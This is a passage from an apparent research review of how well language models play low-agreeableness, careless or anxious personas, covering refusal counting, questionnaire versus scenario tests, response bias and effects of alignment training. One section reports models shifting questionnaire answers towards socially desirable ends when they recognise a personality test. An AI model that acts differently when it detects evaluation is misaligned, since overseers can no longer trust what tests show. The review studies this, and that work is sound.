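Their second experiment set random targets for all five traits and measured the typical error in points out of 100. The best result was 20.9, from Phi-4 with the simplest prompt and targets on a scale of 0 to 10. For comparison, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) calculate in *FATE-5* that always answering 50 would give an error of about 28.9 if targets are spread evenly. With targets on the 100-point scale, five of the nine combinations of model and prompt had larger errors than that. Detailed descriptions of facets raised Phi-4's error on the 10-point scale from 20.9 to 29.4.

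Cho and colleagues repeated the numeric prompts on three models with two other questionnaires. The errors were 20.7 points for Llama 3 8B, 18.0 for Gemma 2 9B and 25.4 for OLMo 2 13B. For OLMo 2, the correlation was 0.94 when it had to reply with a single digit but 0.65 when the question was worded conversationally. These errors combine high and low targets, so they don't show which end was harder either.

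The one clear sign of a model falling short at the undesirable end of a trait comes from Alpaca 7B, an old model from 2023. When Cho and Cheong asked it for the maximum on each trait, it scored 2.60 to 2.73 on neuroticism, below its unprompted 3.01, and 3.85 to 4.37 on the other traits. They suggest that safety training discourages anxious and angry language.

Numeric prompts could test asymmetry more fairly than labels. A target of 20 is as far from the bottom of the scale as 80 is from the top, so researchers could directly compare a model's errors on the two targets for each trait.

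### When a model refuses the questionnaire

Some models refuse to answer the BFI when given no role or persona. In five runs per model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused every time and GPT-4o refused twice, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3 always answered. Adding the team role ended all refusals. Every persona prompt in Samadi and Nixon's experiment included that role, so the asymmetries they found don't depend on how they counted refusals.

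The providers' default scores, measured without the role, do differ. The table lists Claude at exactly 3.00 on four traits, although it refused every request, so its refusals were probably scored as neutral answers. GPT-4o's agreeableness without a role is 3.56. If two of its five runs were also scored as 3.00, the other three averaged about 3.93, almost the same as its 3.91 with the team role.

In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite a ten-item version of the BFI under six personas. Claude answered under five of them and without a persona, but it refused under the "high neuroticism" persona, replying that an AI has no human personality traits.

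This is weak evidence that Claude won't play an anxious person. The prompt began "You are cautious and risk-aware" and included an instruction to hedge when uncertain, which describes a careful adviser more than a neurotic one. Nova Lite's neuroticism fell from 2.0 to 1.0 under the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction to hedge strengthened Claude's trained habit of disclaiming human attributes. If so, Claude was refusing to answer the questionnaire rather than refusing to play the character.

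How researchers count refusals can change the result more than any difference between providers. Suppose a model's default agreeableness score is 4.4. When told to be agreeable, it answers all 100 questionnaires and averages 4.8. When told to be disagreeable, it refuses 40 of the 100 and averages 1.5 on the other 60.

| How to count a refusal | Score after "low" | Shortfall after "low" | Asymmetry for this trait |
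|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Neutral answers (3) | 2.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Default score (4.4) | 2.66 | 1.66 | 1.46 |
| Complete miss (5) | 2.90 | 1.90 | 1.70 |

If a model refuses a fraction *r* of the questionnaires, falls short by *s* on the rest, and each refusal counts as a shortfall of *m*, the measured shortfall is (1 − *r*)*s* + *rm*. When refusals cluster at the undesirable end, dropping them hides the asymmetry, because only the runs in which the model answered remain. If the model refuses every time, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, that end has no score and may be left out of the average. Scoring refusals as complete misses enlarges the asymmetry, because it counts each refusal as a set of perfectly kind answers.

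Neither number is sufficient alone. A paper should report the refusal rate at each end of the trait alongside the average of the completed questionnaires, and the first and last rows of the table can then serve as bounds. It should also report how often the model refuses without a persona, because if that rate is the same, the persona is not causing the refusals.

Formatting failures should be counted separately from refusals. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) did not fill in missing answers and looked at why they were missing. DeepSeek-R1 had 53, mostly because its attempts didn't fit the required format, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had 17, because it refused on safety grounds or asked for more information. They also chose the prompt that produced the fewest refusals, which is sensible for collecting data but means that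 their counts understate how often these models would refuse an ordinary request.

### Which generations have scores at both ends

| Developer | High and low scores available | Newer or other models with partial evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 series: no high/low personas |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4: default and life events; Claude Sonnet 4.6: agreeableness only |
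| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None for Gemini 3 or later |
| xAI | Grok-3 | None for later models |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | None for later models |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 and V4: no high/low personas |
| Alibaba | None | Qwen3-8B: comparison of methods; Qwen3-Max: no high/low personas |
| Moonshot | None | Kimi: no high/low personas |

No published experiment appears to give a full set of high and low scores for GPT-5 or later, Claude 4 or later, Gemini 3 or later, or any Kimi model. The closest evidence for Claude 4 is the agreeableness result from Zhang and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.0 as a cooperative character and 2.5 as a "Skeptic", who prefers correctness to politeness, while Nova Lite scored 5.0 and 1.0. Each score rests on only two items. A sceptic also need not be unkind, so 2.5 may be an accurate portrayal of the character.

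*PTCBENCH* (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in different life situations instead of naming trait levels. In the divorce scenario, its neuroticism rose by more than 14 points from a default of 28.0, and its agreeableness and conscientiousness each fell by more than 12. A newer Claude model can move well towards the undesirable end of all three traits, but the test had no target levels, so it can't show whether the model would fall short of them.

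In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) prompted 14 open models, including Qwen3-8B, towards and away from each trait. Their rankings for Qwen3-8B compare steering methods within each direction, so they don't show whether one direction is harder.

Fedorinina and colleagues tested the widest range of recent models (22), but in Russian and without high or low personas. They found high neuroticism in almost all of them, whereas *PTCBENCH* and Samadi and Nixon found low to moderate levels. The language, questionnaires and models all differ, so the cause is unclear. If newer models do score higher on neuroticism by default, their scores have to rise less when they play an anxious person, and researchers can't assume that the old default profiles still apply.

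### Provider or size?

The ranking of providers by asymmetry differs between studies. Among Kao and Volkova's models, OpenAI's had the smallest asymmetry (0.02), followed by Google's Gemini (0.50) and Anthropic's (1.39). In Samadi and Nixon's experiment, Google's asymmetry was the smallest and Anthropic's was about half of OpenAI's. The two studies tested different models from each company, and Claude 3 Haiku was a smaller, cheaper model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A label such as "Anthropic models resist unpleasant personas" would fit only the first experiment.

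Fitz and colleagues give the best comparison of provider with size because they tested all their models with the same method. Between Llama 3 8B and 70B, the asymmetry differs by 0.32 and the shortfall at the undesirable ends by 0.47. Among the four larger models, which come from three developers, the largest differences are 0.28 and 0.22, respectively. Size therefore mattered at least as much as provider in this study, but the evidence on size comes from only one pair of models from 2024.

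The gaps between providers are wider in Samadi and Nixon's experiment, at 0.37 for the asymmetry and 0.62 for the undesirable shortfall. The four companies don't disclose their models' sizes, so size could explain some of those gaps too. Cho and Cheong's three models differ in both provider and size, so the two effects can't be separated there either. Testing a small and a large current model from each of several companies, with the same prompts and questionnaire, would separate them.

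## Does the result depend on the test used?

The result does depend on the test, most clearly for neuroticism. On the 50-item survey, Kao and Volkova's models played anxious people slightly better than calm ones. On TRAIT, the scenario test from Lee and colleagues, a different set of models played anxious people much worse than calm ones. Researchers can score a persona using the model's description of itself, its choices in hypothetical situations, or ratings of text it writes in character. These methods can give different results even for the same model.

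### From a questionnaire item to a situation

Lee and colleagues built TRAIT from 71 questionnaire items, 44 from the BFI and 27 from the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 turned these items into 1,600 more specific descriptions covering eight traits. For each description, the researchers drew 20 everyday events at random from a large database of common-sense knowledge. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant events and wrote a situation and a question around each, which made 8,000 questions. It also wrote four answers to each question, two showing a high level of the trait and two showing a low level.

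The question about walks began as the BFI item "I'm outgoing and sociable". GPT-4 rewrote this as "I prefer sociable hobbies to quiet, solitary ones", and then as the situation where a walker's friends make the walks less peaceful. An extravert could keep the walks social or invite a new friend to a mindfulness class, while an introvert could walk alone or take up a new quiet hobby.

The researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. They present each question twice, swapping the positions of the high and low answers, and average the probabilities so that any bias toward a particular letter largely cancels out. The trait score is the percentage of questions on which the model favours a high answer.

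The TRAIT score measures how often a model acts in character, not how strongly. A blunt character and a vicious one would both score 0 on agreeableness if they always chose a low answer. On a questionnaire, a model that answers "disagree" where the persona calls for "disagree strongly" misses the intended trait level, but TRAIT has no equivalent of that error.

TRAIT also differs from a questionnaire in that the person in the situation usually wants advice. The walker asks "What should I do?", so the model has to recommend something to someone else, as it would in its usual role as an assistant.

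### How the prompted models scored

In 2024, Lee and colleagues prompted four models to show a high or low level of each of eight traits, with an explanation of the trait taken from the BFI. Across traits and levels, the models chose answers that fitted the prompt 85.2% of the time on average. GPT-4 did so 95.2% of the time and Llama 2 7B Chat 73.3%.

The table gives the scores after the "low" prompt, then after the "high" prompt. We calculated the last three columns from the paper's appendix. All figures are out of 100.

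| Model | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Shortfall, undesirable ends | Shortfall, desirable ends | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.1 / 97.8 | 6.1 / 99.1 | 3.2 / 85.6 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.2 / 89.0 | 31.3 / 98.4 | 30.9 / 84.6 | 18.0 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 11.2 / 86.6 | 33.9 / 94.5 | 14.6 / 62.4 | 27.6 | 11.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 35.3 / 83.9 | 46.9 / 81.2 | 10.7 / 58.7 | 41.2 | 15.2 | 26.0 |

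The mean asymmetry is 12.7 points, or 0.51 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is close to the 0.46 for Kao and Volkova's models, but it comes from different traits. On TRAIT, the models succeeded at high conscientiousness 93.3% of the time and at low conscientiousness 70.5%. They succeeded at high neuroticism 72.3% of the time and at low neuroticism 85.1%. Agreeableness was nearly even, at 89.3% for high and 86.6% for low. Psychopathy, which is outside the Big Five, was also harder to elicit at its unpleasant end, with 79.8% for high and 91.1% for low.

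Low agreeableness may have been easy to prompt because TRAIT's disagreeable answers are mild. In one published example, children are bored at a family gathering, and the disagreeable answer is to tell them to go outside or find something to do. In another, it is to buy a simple stuffed toy for a friend's baby because there is no need to overthink it. Both are much milder than "Insult people", the statement that most of Kao and Volkova's models refused to endorse. GPT-4 wrote these answers, and its training may have kept them polite.

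The conscientiousness result can be explained by how much room the models had to move. Without a persona, the four models scored between 81.6 and 92.6, so they had much further to go down than up. The "low" prompts covered 66% of the available distance on average and the "high" prompts 55%. Room to move doesn't explain the neuroticism result in the two smaller models. Llama 2 7B Chat covered 72% of the distance towards calm but only 32% towards anxious, and Mistral 7B covered 59% and 42%. A larger, 13B-parameter Llama 2 model was better at playing a careless person but no better at playing an anxious one.

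### Why anxious people are harder to play on some tests

One possible reason is acquiescence. Most of the neuroticism items in the 50-item survey describe distress, so agreeing too much makes it easier for a model to play an anxious person and harder to play a calm one. The table orders four experiments by how strongly their neuroticism items lean towards distress, with TRAIT's percentages converted to the 1-to-5 scale.

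| Test and experiment | Items describing distress / calm | Shortfall when told to be calm | Shortfall when told to be anxious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item survey, Kao and Volkova | 8 / 2 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| BFI, Samadi and Nixon | 5 / 3 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| IPIP-NEO, Serapio-García and colleagues | 33 / 27 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| TRAIT, Lee and colleagues | Equal numbers of high and low answers | 0.59 | 1.09 |

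The more balanced the test, the harder the anxious end looks to reach compared with the calm end. Four experiments with different models and prompts can't establish the cause, but a tendency to agree would produce this order. The difference between the two shortfalls changes by about 0.66 from the first row to the last. An extra half to one point of agreement on each survey answer would be enough to cause that change.

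The same explanation fails for conscientiousness. The survey's conscientiousness scale has slightly more ordinary items than reverse-keyed ones, which should make the careless end look harder to reach there than on TRAIT. But the difference between the careless and careful ends was larger on TRAIT (0.91) than on the survey (0.69).

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation either, because for some models the harder level to reach changed between tests. When prompted with adjectives and tested on the IPIP-NEO, GPT-3.5 fell short by 0.84 when told to be calm and 1.26 when told to be anxious. On TRAIT, it fell short by 1.24 for calm and 0.62 for anxious. Llama 2 7B Chat changed in the opposite direction, from 1.97 for calm and 1.50 for anxious on the IPIP-NEO to 0.43 and 1.65 on TRAIT. The persona prompts also differed, so the test may not explain all of the change.

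A third possibility is that giving anxious advice is harder for a chat model than describing itself as anxious. A model can agree with "Often feel blue" just by matching it to the persona prompt. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) treats items that are this easy to match to a trait as a weakness of human questionnaires. On TRAIT, the model has to work out what an anxious person would recommend and then recommend it to someone who asked for help.

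The wording of the question offers some support for this. Two of TRAIT's three wordings ask which answer the model would suggest, and the third gives only the question and the options. The appendix reports three sets of scores, which probably correspond to these wordings in the same order. If so, GPT-4 chose psychopathic answers 37% and 80% of the time when asked for a suggestion, but almost 100% of the time with the plain question. When told to be neurotic, all four models also scored highest on neuroticism with the plain question. GPT-4's asymmetry over the three Big Five traits fell from 10.1 points with the first wording to 0.5 with the third.

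The plain question didn't help every persona. With it, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7 on neuroticism when told to be low on the trait and 59.2 without any persona, so the instruction had no visible effect. Averaging the scores over the three wordings hides such differences between them.

Whether the model chooses an answer or gives a rating probably matters less. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either picked one of three ways of handling its emotions or rated how likely it was to use each one. The characters' traits were related to their strategies in largely the same way in both formats. For example, more conscientious characters were less likely to express their feelings genuinely in either format. That experiment changed only the response format, while TRAIT and the questionnaires differ in both response format and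 situations.

### Refusals without a persona

Another disadvantage of questionnaires is that some models won't answer them. Lee and colleagues measured refusals in eight models that were given no persona. Most were small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024.

| Test | Refused when answering freely | Refused when given multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| BFI | 53.9% | 30.8% |
| IPIP-NEO | 49.5% | 28.1% |
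| TRAIT, Big Five questions | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-3.5 never refused a BFI item, while Tulu 2 7B DPO, a chat model based on Llama 2, refused more than 95% of them. Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 91% with one wording and 30% with another. Models typically refused by saying that an AI has no personal experiences or preferences. That reply makes more sense for an item about the model itself, such as "You are talkative", than for a question about someone else's walks.

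Refusals may also help explain why the same personas had a clearer effect on TRAIT. Lee and colleagues assigned high and low trait levels and checked whether each score moved in the intended direction. It did in 77.5% of cases on TRAIT, 45.0% on the BFI and 40.0% on the IPIP-NEO. If a model refuses to describe itself, its score can't reflect the persona it was assigned. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, where models couldn't refuse, nearly all of them responded strongly to personas on the IPIP-NEO.

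Self-report tests can produce very few refusals. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about chat model behaviors, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The items describe tendencies instead of feelings, and each reply had to follow a fixed format. Every model refused less than 0.1% of the time.

### Removing the flattering answer

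A questionnaire can also make it harder for a model to give a flattering answer. Okada and colleagues made 30 pairs of statements that were about different traits but almost equally desirable. The largest difference within a pair was 0.18 on the 1-to-9 desirability scale. The model had to say which statement was more accurate, and by how much.

For example, "Cut others to pieces" and "Shirk my duties" are almost equally unattractive. A model playing a cruel but hardworking person should choose the first, and it can't make the character look better by choosing the second. On an ordinary rating scale, it could disagree with both.

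The researchers couldn't just count the choices, because every choice in favour of one trait is a choice against another. They used a statistical model in which each statement has a hidden strength that depends on the character's trait level, and the choice between two statements depends on the difference in their strengths. This puts the characters' scores on a common scale.

The same 50 personas took both versions of the test, one using ratings and the other using matched pairs. Instructions to make a good impression shifted the scores much less with matched pairs, and those scores still largely recovered the intended profiles. Matched pairs are therefore a promising way to test whether self-flattering answers cause the asymmetry. However, recovery was measured by correlating the scores with the intended trait levels, which doesn't show whether unpleasant characters missed their intended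 levels by more than pleasant ones.

### Do the tests measure personality at all?

A more basic objection is that Big Five questionnaires don't measure personality in language models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared five such questionnaires and gave the most suitable one to 244 models from 49 families. The original items, written for humans, didn't describe language models adequately, but items adapted for the models did. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher, so they behaved almost like a single trait.

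*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) examines what the differences between models consist of. A person who agrees with "I worry about things" usually disagrees with "I keep my cool". Across about 21,000 people, average answers to these two kinds of neuroticism item correlated at −0.82. Across 56 chat models, the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other.

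If *F* is the average answer to the ordinary items and *R* the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before flipping, they estimate

trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3

A model with *F* = 4 and *R* = 3 would have a trait score of 3.5 and a bias of 0.5 towards agreement. By this method, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. The calculation counts flattery as part of the trait, because flattery moves scores on the two kinds of item in opposite directions.

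Scenario tests can also be biased. Meyer and colleagues found even more bias in tasks involving choices about risk, where some models favoured an option because of its label or position. TRAIT swaps answer positions to guard against this bias, but a third of the answers still changed when Lee and colleagues reversed the order.

Other researchers are less sceptical about the profiles. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that differences between models explained substantial variation and that a model's profile partly persisted when the test was repeated. Fedorinina and colleagues also describe the profiles as coherent and relatively stable. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is stable too, so stability alone doesn't rebut their criticism.

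### What the criticism means for personas

These findings concern differences between models, and Meyer and colleagues tested the models only in their default state. A persona experiment compares one model with itself under different prompts, which produces much larger differences in the trait. For example, if response bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the trait has a standard deviation of 0.1, bias accounts for 90% of the variation. If half the personas instead score 1.5 on the trait and half score 4.5, the trait's standard deviation rises to 1.5 and the share due to bias falls to about 4%.

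But a small share of the variation can still distort the asymmetry. A constant bias leaves the span unchanged but shifts the difference between the two shortfalls. For neuroticism, half a point of extra agreement would change that difference by 0.6 on the 50-item survey, but by only 0.1 on the more balanced IPIP-NEO. Researchers could remove this effect by averaging the ordinary and reverse-keyed items separately, then giving the two averages equal weight.

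Traits may also merge when models are given personas. In 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that persona prompts didn't produce five clearly separate traits. On TRAIT, Machiavellianism and narcissism correlated at 0.97 in prompted models, compared with 0.25 in people. If agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism merge in the same way, a model's falling short on all three is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Still, the traits can't have merged completely in the persona experiments, because Kao and Volkova's models fell short on low agreeableness and low conscientiousness but played anxious people well.

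An asymmetry can be informative even if the questionnaire measures no trait in the model. Meyer and colleagues mention "I like to go to parties" as an item that presupposes a body or a will. The item makes little sense as a description of a chat model, but it can describe the person the model is playing. The score then shows how well the model answers as that person would. Zierahn and colleagues, in their earlier paper *LLMs Aren't Human*, also allow that personality tests may capture changeable patterns of response without measuring a stable trait. A model that fails to answer the questionnaire like a careless person might still write like one, and testing this requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

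### Does the questionnaire score predict the text?

The main evidence comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who had four of their more capable models (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral and GPT-4o) write social media posts as the 2,250 personas from the single-trait experiment, with 25 responses per persona. They then compared personality ratings of the posts with the personas' questionnaire scores, and graded the agreement as excellent for all four models. The questionnaires therefore captured something that also appeared in the models' writing.

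This reply to the critics has two limits. The questionnaire answers and the posts could agree simply because the same adjectives were used to prompt both. The correlation could also be high even if the "extremely unkind" personas wrote only mildly unkind posts.

The evidence from scenario tests is more limited. *Measure what Matters* (2025) presents case studies of individual characters, such as a strict, rule-bound officer and an empathetic one. Scenario answers, questionnaire results and expert judgements were broadly consistent. Neither officer was careless or unkind, so these cases don't test the low levels of conscientiousness and agreeableness that are hard to elicit from models.

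Without personas, the link between self-description and text is much weaker. Contreras compared 25 models' answers about themselves with 151 people's ratings of the models' writing. The correlation averaged 0.09 across five behaviours, and only the one for verbosity was moderate (0.40). The models' rankings on self-descriptions were also unrelated to their rankings on scenario questions about the same behaviours (−0.07). Jung et al. (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't match models' behaviour in tasks and were sometimes inversely related to it.

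The two sets of results are compatible. Ordinary chat models differ little from one another on many traits, so there is little variation for a questionnaire to predict, while "extremely kind" and "extremely unkind" personas differ a great deal. A questionnaire can therefore correlate well with behavior across personas and still be a poor predictor of how a model behaves without a persona.

The choice of rater also matters. One of Contreras's traits covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. Models' self-descriptions on this trait correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only at 0.18 with ratings by people. This difference comes from a single statistical test with 25 models, but it is still a reason to have people check a sample of the text when a chat model judges whether another model has played an unkind person convincingly.

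The table summarises how far each method reaches the undesirable ends and what is most likely to distort its scores.

| Instrument | Did models reach the undesirable ends? | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item survey | Often not for low agreeableness and conscientiousness; mostly yes for high neuroticism | Flattering answers; too few calm items on the neuroticism scale |
| BFI | Close, but further short than at the desirable ends | Models may read "low" as only fairly low |
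| IPIP-NEO with adjectives | Yes for the strongest models | Adjectives cover nearly everything the items measure |
| TRAIT | Mostly yes for low agreeableness; weaker models fell well short on low conscientiousness and high neuroticism | Mild answer options; questions framed as requests for advice; strength of the trait ignored |
| Matched pairs of statements | Unknown, because the published measure is a correlation | Less room for flattery; scores depend on the statistical model |
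| Rated text | Unknown, because the published measure combines all trait levels | Raters' own preferences, especially when the rater is a chat model |

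## Does alignment training cause the asymmetry?

A common explanation for the asymmetry is that alignment training moves a model's default profile towards the desirable ends of the traits, and that this new default makes it harder for persona prompts to move the model the other way. The first claim has good support, at least for agreeableness and neuroticism. The second has much less, because researchers have rarely given the same personas to a model before and after training.

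### How training changes the default profile

The most direct evidence comes from one model at three stages of training. Lee and colleagues gave their scenario test, TRAIT, to the base model Llama 2 7B and to two versions of Tulu 2 7B, a chat model built on it. The first version had only supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The second also had preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. None of the three was given a persona.

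The table gives the change in score at each stage, in points out of 100. The last column shows whether the instruction-tuning data contained more examples of high trait levels (positive) or low ones (negative).

| Trait | Change after instruction tuning | Further change after preference tuning | Balance of instruction-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +0.6 | +0.80 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | −0.8 | +2.70 |
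| Neuroticism | −16.5 | +2.7 | −0.17 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | +1.6 | −1.56 |
| Openness | −8.2 | −0.1 | −31.07 |

Instruction tuning moved agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism towards their desirable ends, but it also lowered extraversion and openness, which people usually prefer to be high. Lee and colleagues compare the typical profile of an aligned model to what people want in a teaching assistant.

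The balance figures come from a classifier that was trained on TRAIT to label a text with a trait and a high or low level, then run over the training data. The direction of the imbalance matched the direction of the change for seven of TRAIT's eight traits. The exception, narcissism, fell by 37.7 points although the data contained slightly more high examples. Seven or more matches would occur by chance only 3.5% of the time if the traits were independent, but they are correlated, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The sizes of the imbalances and the changes also don't correspond, since openness had by far the largest imbalance and the smallest change. The preference-tuning data had almost equal numbers of high and low examples, and the scores hardly changed. The mix of high and low examples therefore probably matters, but a direct test would retrain the model on a rebalanced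 set.

Preference tuning may have a larger effect in other models. *RealBehavior* (2023) reports that personality scores rose sharply between two versions of GPT-3, when OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI may also have changed other things between those versions, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with Tulu 2.

### Comparing base models with aligned ones

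Lee and colleagues compared nine models. The aligned models averaged 78.3 on agreeableness and 91.0 on conscientiousness, while the base models averaged 66.7 and 81.7. The two groups consist largely of different models, so alignment training may not explain all of the gap.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing six base models with their tuned versions. Each model took the BFI 27 times, with different system prompts and levels of randomness in the answers. The tuned models scored higher on agreeableness and openness and lower on neuroticism. The difference in conscientiousness was not significant, though the estimate was lower for the tuned models.

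The size of these shifts is harder to judge. Han and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether a set of trait scores came from a tuned model. With the other traits held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in agreeableness multiplied the odds that the scores came from a tuned model by about 2.1, and the same increase in neuroticism multiplied them by 0.3. The regression coefficients don't measure how many standard deviations apart the groups are, although Han and colleagues interpret them that way.

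Tuned models also answered more consistently, with significantly less variation between runs for every Big Five trait except agreeableness. The reduction is 40% in the paper's text but 60% to 66% in a figure caption. These runs didn't include prompts to adopt a different personality, so they don't show whether a more consistent default is also harder to change.

More consistent answers could also explain part of the shift in the averages. Random answers pull a score towards the middle of the scale, so a model that answers less randomly will show more of whatever leaning it already had. This might explain some of the rise in agreeableness on TRAIT, where random answers would score 50. It can't explain the openness scores, which were closer to 50 in the aligned models (56.3) than in the base models (67.8).

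The largest comparison had similar results to the others. Zierahn and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions within their set of 244 models and found a systematic shift towards socially desirable traits.

Alignment training isn't the only source of the pleasant default, however, because the base models already score well above 50 on agreeableness (66.7) and conscientiousness (81.7). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether this comes from pretraining text about AI by comparing models trained on different mixtures, some with most discussion of AI removed and some with added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. The base models' Big Five scores on TRAIT differed little, though the model trained on the least text about AI scored closest to chance.

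Newer models are still agreeable, conscientious and low in neuroticism by default. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave the BFI to three OpenAI models 20 times each. GPT-5 averaged 4.27 on agreeableness, 4.69 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.66, 3.55 and 3.04. GPT-3.5 scored almost the same as GPT-5 on agreeableness and neuroticism but lower on conscientiousness, at 4.06.

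### When a model recognises the test

A model's default profile also depends on whether it can detect that it is taking a personality test. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores moved towards the socially preferred ends by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, when each prompt contained 20 items instead of one. Conscientiousness moved the most, from 3.25 to 4.20.

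The next table compares ten items per prompt with one. It gives the average change over the five traits.

| Model | Change in points | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
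| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The longer prompts could have changed the answers for other reasons, such as each answer influencing the next. Salecha and colleagues therefore also told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, while showing it only one item per prompt. Its scores shifted about as much as they did with five items per prompt, which suggests that recognising the test caused much of the shift. The effect also persisted when they reworded the items, shuffled them and changed the randomness of the answers.

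According to Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, the researchers think the bias comes from the last stage of training, in which people choose the answers they prefer. Their results give this only mixed support. text-davinci-002 came before OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback to the series, but its scores shifted twice as much as those of Llama 2 70B Chat, which was trained on human preferences. The experiment included no base models, which would have provided the most direct comparison.

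No one appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. In the nearest recent result, *GenPT* found that wording stressing social desirability systematically shifts models' questionnaire scores, including on the Big Five. The shifts were largest for questions about suicidal thoughts.

### Could a skewed default produce the asymmetry by itself?

Because of the headroom problem, a pleasant default can create an asymmetry even in a model that follows every persona equally well. Suppose both prompts cover the same share *s* of the distance between the default score *D* and the end of the scale. For agreeableness or conscientiousness, the model falls short by (1 − *s*)(*D* − 1) at the low end and by (1 − *s*)(5 − *D*) at the high end. The difference is

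asymmetry = 2(1 − *s*)(*D* − 3)

For neuroticism, 3 − *D* replaces *D* − 3. The asymmetry therefore depends on how far the default leans towards the desirable end and how much of that default remains in the persona.

Instruction tuning moved Llama 2 7B towards the desirable ends of the three traits by an average of 16.6 points, or 0.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. If prompts moved the model 75% of the way from its default score to the targeted end of the scale, both before and after tuning, the asymmetry would grow by 0.33. That is a large part of the average asymmetry of 0.46 in Kao and Volkova's models, and it would arise even if the model were not especially reluctant to play unpleasant characters.

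The way researchers present the questionnaire could matter just as much. GPT-4's default scores on these three traits were an average of only 0.34 points from the middle, towards the desirable ends, with one item per prompt, and 1.20 points with 20 items. At 75% coverage, the predicted asymmetry would be 0.17 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. This would fit the larger asymmetry in Kao and Volkova's experiment, where models received the whole survey. These predictions depend on the same default still influencing a model when it has a persona.

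Training also changes *s*, probably in the opposite direction. Base models often answer so inconsistently that a persona has little effect. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2-Chat model produced more reliable and valid personality profiles than the largest base Llama 2, which is ten times its size. If tuning makes a model better at following personas, it can reduce the asymmetry even while making the default more pleasant.

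As an extreme example, a base model that scored 81.7 on conscientiousness and ignored every persona would miss the careless end by 81.7 points and the careful end by 18.3, an asymmetry of 63 points for that trait. The four aligned models that Lee and colleagues prompted had an asymmetry of only 23 points. Among the aligned models in Samadi and Nixon's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's default leaned almost twice as far towards the desirable ends as Grok-3's, but its asymmetry was only a third as large because it followed the personas more closely.

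### Does one-sided training make a model harder to steer?

The second step of the training explanation is that training also weakens a prompt's power to move the model away from its skewed default. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this directly in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, though with cultural values instead of personality traits.

They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a value such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side in each run, covering both sides of six values. At checkpoints during training, they recorded which answer the model gave by default and whether it could follow an instruction to answer from either side. The test questions included topics absent from the training data.

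The models soon chose the trained side by default on almost every test question, and with more training they became worse at following instructions to take the other side. This happened with supervised tuning and two forms of preference training. When an instruction failed, the model gave the trained side's answer regardless of the prompt.

The paper gives a formula for the best possible outcome of preference training, which helps explain how this could happen:

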